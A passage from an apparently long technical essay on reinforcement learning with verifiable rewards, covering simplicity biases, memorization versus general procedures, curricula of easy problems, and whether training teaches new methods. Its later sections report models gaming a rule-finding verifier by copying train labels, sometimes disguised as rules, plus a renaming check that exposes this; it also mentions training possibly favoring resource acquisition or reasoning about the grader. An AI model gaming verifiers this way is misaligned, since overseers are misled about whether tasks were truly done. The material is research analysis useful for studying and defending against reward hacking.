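| 10 | 310 | 858 | 606 | 1,000 |
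| 100 | 3,100 | 3,184 | 662 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 31,000 | 26,442 | 1,220 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 310,000 | 259,024 | 6,800 | 1,000 |

Carrying becomes the shorter policy once the number of problems $N$ satisfies

$$N > \frac{K_{\text{carry}} - K_{\text{shortcut}}}{31\,d}$$

where each $K$ is the length of a rule. This takes 16 problems when $d$ is 83% and about 650 when it is 2%. When $d$ is zero, ignoring carries is the shorter policy however large the set, so premise 3 depends on premise 2.

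The lengths of the two rules are assumptions, and they depend on the programming language. In a language with addition built in, the correct procedure takes only a few bits. A standard theorem limits this effect. For any two general-purpose languages, switching from one to the other changes every description length by at most some fixed number of bits. Because a table keeps growing with the data, switching languages only changes how much data it takes for the table to become longer than the correct procedure. But a patchwork of rules that covers all sums has a fixed length, so switching languages can make it shorter than the correct procedure, and more data would not change that.

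### Memorized tasks and a general method

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured a crossover of this kind in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The network receives up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and a noisy weighted sum of them, and has to predict the sum for the next input. The training set contains $M$ different lists of weights and unlimited examples for each.

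The network can memorize the $M$ lists of weights and find the one that best fits the examples, or it can use ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates any list of weights from the examples. Memorizing gives lower error in training, because a network that has memorized the candidates can identify the right one from fewer noisy examples. Ridge regression does better on new lists of weights.

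The switch occurred between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that range, more examples per task made the network's predictions more like those of the memorizing method. Above it, more examples made them more like those of ridge regression, even though memorizing would have reduced the training error further. Storing 16,384 lists takes 131,072 numbers, whereas the ridge regression formula stays the same size regardless of the number of tasks.

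A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Penalizing large parameters also lowered the threshold but reduced accuracy somewhat. Increasing the weights per task from eight to 16, and then to 32, only about doubled the threshold each time.

All of this comes from supervised training, in which the network receives the correct number for every prediction. An outcome reward for a long solution gives much less information. A designer therefore can't use the thresholds to work out how many task families RLVR needs, but they show that gradient training can arrive at a general method even when a memorized one would fit better.

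Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They assume that a network starts with a preference for simple methods, so that a method of description length $K$ has a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, adjusted by an exponent $\beta$ for how costly the method is for a transformer. Without the adjustment, a 33-entry table of sums would start out about 8 million times less probable than the 1,000-bit rule, because it is 23 bits longer. After $N$ training steps, the odds of memorizing ($M$) over generalizing ($G$) are

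$$\log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much memorizing reduces the training loss, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how fast evidence accumulates. The first term grows with training and the second with the number of tasks. A network can therefore generalize early and memorize later, and more tasks delay the switch to memorizing. With only three fitted constants, the formula closely predicted the networks' behavior on regression and two other kinds of task.

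Wurgaft and colleagues' results also cast doubt on a fixed task-diversity threshold. In an exercise about drawing balls from urns, they found a slow drift toward memorizing even with many tasks. Raventós and colleagues, however, had found no such drift above their threshold when they trained a small network four times as long. A theoretical analysis, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), supports the broader pattern. In its example, the error on new tasks grows as training continues with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100.

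If the formula carries over to RLVR, it is encouraging for cases where a table and a correct procedure both earn full reward. $\Delta L$ is then zero, and the simpler policy stays favored however long training lasts. But a model that has learned to carry but gets 10% of sums wrong earns less than a perfect table would. $\Delta L$ is then positive, and training on a fixed set of problems eventually favors the table. Wider networks also penalized complexity less in these experiments and memorized more, which suggests that large models may need more varied problems.

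### Patchworks of fixed size

Language models that answer arithmetic problems without written steps seem to use neither a table nor column addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and recorded how the answer changed. In this way they identified about 200 important neurons in each of 16 layers, or about 3,200 for each arithmetic operation.

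Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to a recognizable pattern. One neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each makes the answers that fit its pattern slightly more likely, and together they usually single out the right one. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems that fit it by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The paper calls this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". In another model, it was already the main source of correct answers at the earliest saved training checkpoint with good arithmetic.

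The table calculation leaves out this alternative, a patchwork of patterns. There are about 500,000 sums with a total of at most 1,000, and a list of 3,200 patterns is much shorter than a list of 500,000 answers. But each neuron has thousands of weights, so the patchwork isn't short when measured by its number of parameters. Whether it is simpler than carrying depends on whether training keeps the number of patterns or the number of parameters small.

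The result is limited evidence against premise 3. The models learned arithmetic from ordinary text, where nothing rewarded them for getting every sum right. Their patchwork makes mistakes, so an outcome reward would still favor a perfect procedure if the model ever sampled one. The models also read each number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes column addition awkward, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read digits separately might work differently. They also cite earlier studies in which small networks trained on a single operation, such as modular addition, learned a compact algorithm.

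A procedure that is short for a programmer can be long for a transformer. Suppose the task is to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A program needs one bit of memory, which it flips each time it reads a one. This takes 100 sequential steps for a string of 100 digits, but a transformer with a few layers has only a few steps before it answers. It can instead count all the ones at once and then look up whether the count is odd.

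In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that such parallel solutions exist for every finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and has a fixed number of possible states. The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. They also trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings, though individual runs were unstable.

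Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they skip the sequential steps, but counting the ones and checking whether the total is odd is a valid method. The weakness is in the lookup, because a random string of 100 digits contains between 35 and 65 ones about 99.8% of the time, so training includes almost no other counts. The network's accuracy fell on strings with unusual counts and on longer strings. Even a million different random strings can leave this gap, which a designer could close by varying the proportion of ones.

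The network avoided these failures when it learned to write down the state after every symbol and to attend mainly to recent text. Each written state serves as one step of the loop. A reasoning model can use its trace in the same way, so a step-by-step procedure may be much simpler for it than for a model that must answer at once. But the training data in this experiment supplied the correct intermediate states, which an outcome reward does not.

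A follow-up, *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024), tested a broader class of automata that compute numbers. Training produced accurate parallel solutions for more than half of them. The number of layers required did not always match the theory, and for some automata no depth tested was enough. Training may therefore not produce a short solution even when one exists.

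### Simplicity relative to the starting model

RLVR starts from a pretrained model, so the relevant measure of simplicity may be the length of the change to that model rather than the length of the whole policy. If the model already carries correctly in a quarter of its solutions, selecting that method takes about 2 bits, compared with about 10 bits if it does so in one solution in a thousand. Selecting a shortcut that the model already uses half the time takes 1 bit, however long the shortcut is as a program.

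In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report a bias of this kind. Among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tended toward those closest to the starting model. They measured closeness by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same outputs. Supervised training on outside examples could end up much farther away. They found this in both language models and robot-control models, and it explains why reinforcement learning preserved more of the models' existing abilities. For premise 4, this means that the preferred policy is simple only if the starting model is already close to a simple policy that works.

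*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a harsher version in a toy model, where reasoning is a path through a tree of statements. A path is "easy" if the starting model already assigns it a high probability. One example is whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11. Comparing the digits from left to right is an easy path, and calculating is a rare one. Both give the right answer here, but only calculating works for comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0.

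Their theorem covers GRPO and several related methods when used without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With enough training, the probability of every rare path falls toward zero, including paths that some problems require. The model then fails on those problems, which it could occasionally solve before. They also prove that leaving out easy problems or adding the drift penalty helps preserve the rare paths.

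The theorem depends on two assumptions that favor this outcome. First, the probability that a path works on a problem is proportional to how likely the starting model is to take it, so more common paths succeed more often. Second, the policy receives only the type of question, so it cannot compare digits on one problem and calculate on the next problem of the same type, whereas a real language model receives the whole problem. Bu and colleagues say they do not claim that their results apply directly to large models.

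### Which policies reinforcement learning reaches first

*Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma et al., 2025) tested what happens when several output formats earn the same reward. Ordinarily the model has to write a reasoning section and then an answer section. The experiments also rewarded answers with no reasoning section and formats that alternate between reasoning and answer sections. In every run, across six models and three training algorithms, the model ended up giving only the answer.

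This usually made it less accurate. The same model trained with the strict format scored higher in 21 of 24 comparisons. The average gap was 3.6 points, and the largest was 8.2, for a 12-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Each output also earned a reward for correctness, so the answer-only policy was often not the best available.

Sanyal and colleagues also offered equal rewards for three mutually exclusive formats. Every run converged on the simplest, which required only a box around the answer. When the formats were nested, so that the hardest also satisfied the other two, the models learned the box first. They still learned it first when the hardest format earned four times the reward, but in that case they learned the other two together.

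These results fit a preference for simplicity, but they could also arise if the model almost never produced the harder formats by chance, because the update would then have had nothing to reinforce. In the test with exclusive formats, the rewards for the harder formats stayed at their starting level throughout. The experiments also concern the layout of the output, and a short layout is not the same as a simple method of solving the problem.

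The preferred format was also not simply the closest to the starting model. The policy moved far from that model and found the short format when the penalty for drift was weak, but it stayed closer and got less reward when the penalty was three times as strong. The bias toward nearby policies that Shenfeld and colleagues describe applies among policies that succeed at the task, and the nearest of these can still be far from the starting model.

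Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, measured complexity and reward in the same training runs. They used a simplified version of the maze game with a mouse and cheese, an open grid of 11 by 11 cells. In the main runs, the cheese had a random position in 60% of episodes and was in the top-left corner in the rest. The policy went through three stages, with long plateaus and fairly sudden changes between them:

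| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes directly to the cheese | 329 |

The complexity figures are local learning coefficients averaged over 25 runs. The coefficient is low when many small changes to a network's parameters barely affect its performance. It measures how simple a policy is for a particular network and task, and it can differ from the policy's description length.

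Elliott and colleagues derive the order of the stages from an idealized learner that weighs policies by Bayesian inference. After $n$ episodes, it favors the policy with the lowest value of

$$nG + \lambda \log n$$

where $G$ is the regret per episode and $\lambda$ the complexity. The first term grows faster, so a simple policy with high regret can lead early and a complex one with low regret takes over later. The change comes at the $n$ that solves

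$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}{G_1 - G_2}$$

Heading for the corner is less complex than going to the cheese by about 203. If heading for the corner loses 0.1 of reward per episode, going to the cheese becomes the favored policy after about 20,000 episodes. If it loses 0.01, the switch takes about 250,000 episodes, and if it loses nothing, the simpler policy stays favored indefinitely. A shortcut loses at most $d$ per episode, so if $d$ is small, a model can still have the shortcut when training stops, even though the intended procedure would replace it with enough training.

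In this game the intended policy is the most complex of the three, and training reaches it because the simpler ones earn less reward. The policy skipped the second stage when there was more variety, with a random cheese position in 70% of episodes, and the reward fell only slowly with path length. Premise 3 instead compares the intended procedure with a patchwork that also succeeds everywhere. In this game, such a patchwork might store a separate route for each cheese position, but Elliott and colleagues did not measure one.

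The link between the idealized learner and ordinary training is also a conjecture, and the episode counts above only illustrate the formula. The experiment used one small environment and a network without pretraining. A language model that already has a method for the task could start at a later stage, or with a shortcut more complex than the intended procedure.

If the trade-off holds more widely, training on a very diverse set of tasks may select a policy the designers did not want. Elliott and colleagues suggest that acquiring resources could be simpler to represent than many policies tailored to separate environments, and that training might select it even if it earned somewhat less reward. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough diversity can make reasoning about the grader dominant, however unlikely it is at the start. The diversity required follows roughly a power law in that starting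 probability.

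## Whether training can find the correct procedure

Premise 4 also requires that training can find the intended procedure. An update can reinforce that procedure only if the model samples it. In the earlier formula, $\Delta p = \eta\,p(1-p)(a-b)$, the share of valid reasoning, $p$, hardly changes when it is close to zero, even if valid reasoning always succeeds and guessing never does. If one solution in a million followed the intended procedure, a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would sample it about five times.

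*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task simple enough that it is possible to prove when training overcomes this problem. Success depends on whether the training set includes easy instances.

### Two chains

Each problem consists of two separate chains of $n$ points. The model receives a starting point and the links in arbitrary order, and has to find the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. Suppose the chains are 4 → 7 → 2 → 6 and 5 → 1 → 8 → 3, and the starting point is 4. The model writes one point at a time until it writes 6 or 3. The reward is 1 for 6 and 0 for 3, whatever the model wrote before.

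A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this task in one step once the chains are long enough. Each layer performs one round of parallel computation, and Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a fixed number of rounds would be enough only if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory were false. The same holds for any fixed number of written steps. (The parallel solutions for automata avoid this limit by using more layers for longer inputs.)

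If the model can write any number of steps, a single layer is enough, and more than one policy works. The direct policy always writes the next point in the chain, such as 7, then 2, then 6. A wandering policy usually steps backward, sometimes steps forward and almost never switches to the other chain. It can write thousands of points before it reaches an end, but it nearly always reaches the right one. Both policies can come arbitrarily close to full reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one training will find.

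### With and without easy problems

The difficulty of a problem is the number of steps from the starting point to the end of the chain. Theorem 2 covers training sets in which a share $c$ of the problems start within some fixed distance of the end, a distance that doesn't grow with $n$. After a training time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

every step the model writes goes forward along the chain with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds for any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. To get through a whole chain reliably, $\varepsilon$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$, which makes the required time grow as $n^4$. That is still polynomial.

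Theorem 3 covers training sets without easy problems, where every starting point is at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. The probability of any set of outputs stays within $\varepsilon$ of its value before training until a time of order $\varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. For long chains, the model therefore learns essentially nothing in any realistic amount of training.

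A simplified version shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose the model steps forward 80% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. A solution is valid if it never jumps, so $a$ is 1, $b$ is 0.5 and $p$ is $0.8^k$ for a problem with $k$ steps. For two steps, $p$ is 64% and $\Delta p$ is $0.115\eta$. For 50 steps, $p$ is 0.0014% and $\Delta p$ is about 16,000 times smaller. The model still earns a reward on half of the 50-step problems, but almost all of those rewards go to solutions that jumped and reached the correct end by chance.

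Short problems help with long ones because the same parameters control every step. Once training on short problems has raised the probability of a forward step to 99%, the model completes a 50-step chain without a jump about 60% of the time. The long problems then begin to provide a useful signal too.

Ran-Milo and colleagues describe the result as an implicit bias toward efficient reasoning. One reason is that every extra step gives the model another chance to switch chains. Ignoring switches, a model that goes forward 90% of the time and backward 10% needs about 12.5 steps to advance ten points, while one that goes forward 55% of the time needs about 100. As long as the model sometimes switches by mistake, the more direct policy receives more reward. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training favors the simpler of two policies with equal reward.

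### What the proof assumes

The model in the proof has a single attention layer without the usual softmax. Training adjusts only the attention weights, uses exact average gradients instead of sampled ones, and starts from a model that treats all points alike. The model can output only points and cannot output the same one twice in a row. Theorem 2 also requires every problem to be either easy or very hard, though Ran-Milo and colleagues think a better proof could drop this condition.

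The most important assumption in the argument about varied problems is that the starting model steps forward more often than backward and switches chains at least sometimes. The theorem therefore explains how training strengthens a weak habit of reasoning correctly, but assumes that the habit itself comes from pretraining. If a model began close to the wandering policy, it would already earn almost full reward, so the reward would do little to push it toward the direct policy. A toy model from the research group Geodesic suggests that when two strategies earn the same reward, training can even widen an initial gap in how often the model uses them, because the update is larger for the one it samples more often.

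Most of the other assumptions seem to matter less. In small experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained all the weights of a one-layer model with sampled gradients, starting from random values close to zero. With chains of 12 points and training on the full range of problems, the model solved 99.3% of test problems and took the direct route in 94.2%. It did slightly better when they trained it only on problems with at most four steps, solving every test problem by the direct route, including those with 11 steps.

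### Equations for language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained ordinary language models on a related task. Each problem lists 15 variables in shuffled order, each equal to 0 or 1. Most are defined by equations such as $x_8 = x_{12} + x_{14} - 1 \pmod 2$, at least one has a known value, and the model has to find a particular variable. Difficulty is the length of the longest path of equations from a known value to the target. The reward depended on the final answer and the output format, and the prompt said nothing about how to reason. The table shows accuracy on the hardest level:

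| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only (15) | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All levels up to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| All levels up to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

The models trained only on hard problems did about as well as random guessing between the two possible answers, 0 and 1. The test used the same kind of problem they had trained on, yet models that had never seen that kind did far better.

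These mixtures are also more varied than the hard set, so variety itself could explain the difference. To test this, Ran-Milo and colleagues compared two training sets, each split equally among three levels. Qwen scored 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, and 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. The share of the hardest problems and the amount of training were the same. The first set covers a wider range of difficulty, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of easier problems from the effect of a wider range. It does show that a model can learn nothing from a set with several levels and any number of different instances if all of them are too hard for it at the start.

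How easy a problem is depends on the model. In a second experiment, a small model had learned from worked solutions with up to ten operations, and the test problems needed 20. Adding problems with as few as ten operations was enough to help. Training on problems with 10, 13, 17 and 20 operations gave a score of 80.2%, while training on 17, 18, 19 and 20 gave 48.2%. (These scores are lenient, because a problem counted as solved if at least one of 128 tries was right.) Problems can also be too easy. Ran-Milo and colleagues mention that training only on very simple equations did not prepare the models for the hardest level, unlike in the experiment with chains.

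To see which method the model had learned, they used a version of the task in which the relevant variables form a single chain. The efficient method is to trace the chain back from the target to a known value and then calculate forward. GPT-5.1 judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained model followed this method. The sample left out wrong answers, and GPT-5.1 saw only the written text.

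### When every reward is zero

In the chain and equation tasks, a model that cannot reason still gets half the reward by guessing. When answers are hard to guess, it gets no reward, so GRPO makes no update.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies this case with a search problem. Several branches lead out from a central point, and the model has to write the path from the center to a given endpoint. With ten branches of length ten, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded. Neither a variant of GRPO nor three algorithms meant for rare rewards improved it. One of the three, VinePPO, credits each step with how much it changes the success rate of solutions that continue from there. If no continuation succeeds, every step gets zero credit.

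Changing the data worked where changing the algorithm had not. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the hard graphs with easier ones in equal shares and went back to the plain algorithm:

| Easier graphs in the mixture | How the model solved them | Learned to solve the hard graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 branches of length 5 | Tried two branches and then answered | No |
| 5 branches of length 2 | Looked up the endpoint in the list of links | No |
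| 5 branches of length 5 | Searched the branches | Yes |
| All three kinds | Searched the branches | Yes |

In the first two mixtures, the model learned a shortcut for the easy half, and its average reward stopped rising at about 0.5. The hard graphs were distinguishing problems for both shortcuts and made up half of the training set, so $d$ was 50%. A $d$ of 2% was enough to change what agents learned in CoinRun, but 50% had no effect here. The model failed on the hard graphs whichever method it tried, so a better method never earned more reward than the shortcut.

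Both shortcuts failed on graphs with five branches of length five, but the model could still solve these graphs occasionally. A model trained only on them solved about 65% of the hard graphs without seeing any during training. Prakash and Buvanesh point out that a designer often cannot tell in advance which easy problems will help. They recommend including every available level of difficulty, since the mixture of all three kinds worked even though two of them had failed on their own.

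### New procedures or better use of old ones

If RLVR can reinforce only what a model already samples, it may never teach a new procedure. Researchers have argued about this since 2025. Training on a single problem has worked, and base models catch up with RLVR-trained models on pass@k when they get enough tries. Both findings support the view that RLVR mainly draws out existing abilities.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared which questions trained models and their starting models could solve, with up to 16,384 tries per question. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions that its starting model could not, but failed on 175 that its starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388. In six such comparisons, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, at most 2% of the questions the trained model solved were questions its starting model could not solve. On one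 set of graph-coloring problems, training raised first-try accuracy from 12% to 96% but added no newly solved problems, since both models solved all of them within 2,048 tries.

Like pass@k, these counts include lucky answers. On AIME 2024, the starting model reached the correct answer to 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 tries, compared with 83.3% for an earlier version of the trained model. Answers on that exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would include the right one 99.97% of the time. The trained model may have scored lower only because its wrong answers had become less varied.

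The result also depends on when training stops. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a way to combine given numbers into a target number. Pass@256 rose from 22.8% to 59.6% in the first 50 steps and then fell to 38.5% by step 275. Part of the early rise came from learning the output format, which the base model rarely got right. The later fall came mostly from the model's choice of first move. Zhou and Li took openings that the model had largely stopped using and supplied the first number and operation. The share of solutions that successfully completed such an opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same help, the model from step 50 had completed only 11.3%. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them.

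*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) likewise attributes falling pass@256 to training for too long on problems the model already solves. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. The model must have had a small chance of solving some of these problems, or training would have had no successes to reinforce.

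*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a new ability. Its problems come from a computer game about sorting robots by the colors on their tapes, and the model has to write its solutions in a programming language invented for the study, which no model could have seen in pretraining. In one family of problems, the program has to accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colors. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 tries each. That result is consistent with a success rate of up to about one in 4,000, but ordinary GRPO, which sampled 768 programs per step, also made no progress.

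Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This is still an outcome reward, because it depends only on the finished program. Progress stopped after about 100 steps with almost no program passing every test, so they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it rose suddenly, and the final model solved nearly every problem. Even a success rate of one in 10,000 during the plateau would have given the algorithm about 35 rewarded programs.

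Easier problems could replace the partial credit, but only if they required a similar method. Training first on recognizing color patterns led to near-complete success, while training first on problems about as difficult that treated the colors as binary numbers did not. In a harder family of problems, partial credit never led to a complete solution.

### Combining known steps

A procedure can also be new because it combines familiar steps in a new way. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented functions that transform text strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model could then solve combinations it had not practiced, including combinations of more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task whose individual steps the model already knew. Yuan and colleagues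 report that reinforcement learning on the functions one at a time did not teach the model to combine them.

Other work supports the second finding. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models trained on single operations on data structures did not reliably learn to chain them, and *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for most pairs of mathematical skills. Training on every skill a task needs can therefore be insufficient if the model never practices combining them. Programming may be an exception. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls with one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving box, and it solved 60% to 70% of problems with two. They suggest that merging two pieces of code is easier than merging two strategies. The model's success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a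 different kind of solution.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested directly how much depends on the starting model. Their problems use arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers. Half give a starting number and a series of operations and ask for the result, and half give the result and ask for the starting number. The first kind is easiest to solve by working forward and the second by working backward, though either method can solve both. Three copies of one model learned from worked solutions that used only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning, or a random mixture. All three then trained with GRPO on the same longer problems:

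| Method in the worked solutions | Accuracy before RLVR, on short problems | Accuracy after RLVR, on longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | about 80% | at least 95% |

The model that started with both methods learned which to use for each kind of problem. The other two started with one method each and got better at using it. Half of their training problems needed the other method, but neither model learned it, and they hardly improved on those problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies in any of their runs.

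Studies of changes inside the network also disagree. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, measured how well simple classifiers could detect reasoning mistakes from a model's internal activity, and found almost no change across 13 checkpoints. But the model's accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal reasoning-related features that were inactive early in training and active at the end.

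Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. In the simplified chain example, the untrained model already takes correct steps 80% of the time, but it completes a 50-step chain without a jump only about once in 70,000 attempts. Training that makes such completions routine strengthens an existing tendency, but it also produces a procedure that the model almost never carried out before. The experiments are consistent with RLVR building long procedures from steps that a model already takes. They offer much less support for the idea that RLVR finds methods whose first steps the model never takes.

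### Distinguishing problems within reach

The failed graph mixtures show that counting distinguishing problems is not enough. Suppose 2% of the training problems expose a shortcut, and the model solves each of them by valid reasoning once in 1,000 tries. If the model samples a group of eight solutions per problem, fewer than 1% of the groups for these problems contain a valid solution, or about one group in 6,000 over the whole training set. If the model instead reasons validly on these problems once in ten tries, about one group in 90 over the whole set contains a valid solution to one of them. The pressure against the shortcut is then roughly 70 times stronger, even though the share of distinguishing problems is still 2%.

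Premise 2 therefore needs a stricter condition. For each shortcut, the training set must include problems on which the shortcut fails and the model already succeeds some of the time by valid reasoning. Adding problems doesn't help if they are so hard or strange that the model never solves them, or so easy that the shortcut solves them too. Adaptive difficulty can keep problems within reach as the model improves, but the easiest problems must still be ones that the model can sometimes solve and the shortcut can't.

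## Shortcuts that generalize as well as the intended procedure

Some shortcuts earn the reward on every problem the verifier can grade, so $d$ is zero for any training set that uses that verifier. The sorting checker with a missing test was an invented case, but in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a real one in the rule-finding benchmark that Gupta and Joshi describe.

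### Listing the trains

The benchmark, SLR-Bench, has 1,000 logic problems at 20 levels of difficulty. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that holds for all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, so a valid rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

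The usual verifier applies the model's output to the trains in the problem and checks whether the resulting labels match the given ones. It compares labels rather than text because the same rule can be written in many equivalent ways. But the output "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" also produces the right labels, and a model can write it by copying the labels from the question, without using any information about the cars.

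Helff and colleagues gave each problem once to a range of models and counted outputs that passed this check without containing a general rule:

| Model | RLVR | Hard problems solved by a general rule | Hard problems passed by a shortcut | Shortcuts in all 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 50% | 0.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | Presumed | 44% | 24% | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | Presumed | 23% | 7% | 32 |
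| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | Presumed | 8% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Presumed | 3% | 74% | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 3% | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| Olmo-3 7B | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | Presumed not | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 1% | 0% | 0 |

The usual verifier would have given GPT-5 Nano about 77% on the hard problems and the much stronger GPT-5 about 50%.

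Shortcuts became more common as the problems got harder. Helff and colleagues count 40 in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. Difficulty favors the shortcut here, although it is often a good defense against guessing. Finding a rule gets harder while copying the labels always works, so training keeps reinforcing copying until no other strategy is left.

The abstract concludes that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but the table supports this less strongly than it may seem to. Nearly three quarters of the shortcuts come from GPT-5 Nano, and OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT-5 models. Two of the three Olmo models, whose training is public, took no shortcuts. GPT-5 Mini also took none when it reasoned briefly. GPT-4o wrote about a quarter as much text, so it may have taken none partly because it reasons so little before answering.

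Olmo-3.1 32B is a more useful comparison. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, it differs from Olmo-3 32B only in about three more weeks of RLVR, and its count rose from 0 to 13. But 13 is a small count, and Olmo-3.1 also solved fewer of the easiest problems (81%, compared with 99%), a drop that extra training alone would not be expected to cause.

The best evidence that RLVR can cause the behavior comes from two training runs. Helff and colleagues started both from the same seven-billion-parameter Olmo model, taken from the stage before RLVR, and trained each for about 500 steps on SLR-Bench. One run used the usual verifier, and the other used a stricter one that rejects lists. In the run with the usual verifier, the model's scores under the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. Then the score under the usual verifier kept rising, while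 the score under the stricter one leveled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10. In the run with the stricter verifier, the two scores stayed together throughout. There was only one run of each kind, and the model was fairly small, but the runs differed only in the verifier.

### Renaming after the answer

The stricter check, which Helff and colleagues call isomorphic verification, renames the trains and cars after the model has answered. Train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, but a red car stays red. The verifier then applies the model's original output to the renamed problem. The rule "A train is eastbound if it has a red car" still gives the right labels, but "Train0 is eastbound" fails because it gives t1 no label. An output that passes the usual check but fails this one counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the output, so researchers can use it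 on commercial models whose weights and reasoning traces are private.

The same renaming would not expose the shortcut if it only varied the problems. If a generator gave every train a new random name, the model would copy the new names into its list. Varying the colors, the number of cars and the hidden rule would not help either. The variation exposes the shortcut only if it comes after the model answers and before the check, when the model can't adapt to it.

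Renaming also exposed lists that looked like rules. In one problem, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or one of several other cars, each listed by name. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have put pressure on models to hide their shortcuts. But the usual verifier also accepts an undisguised list, so it doesn't reward hiding one. A model may have written its list as a rule simply because the prompt called for a rule.

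A model could also pass the stricter check by describing each eastbound train in full, since the renaming doesn't change the names of colors and other attributes. Its rule would be that a train is eastbound if it has a long red car and a short blue one, or two short green ones, and so on. This rule would pass as long as no westbound train fits one of the descriptions, but it is hardly more general than the list was. Applying the output to new trains would expose the problem, but it could also reject good answers, because a handful of trains may fit several sensible rules that disagree about the next train. In the earlier notation, this would lower $a$, the probability that valid reasoning earns the reward.

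### What a human would believe

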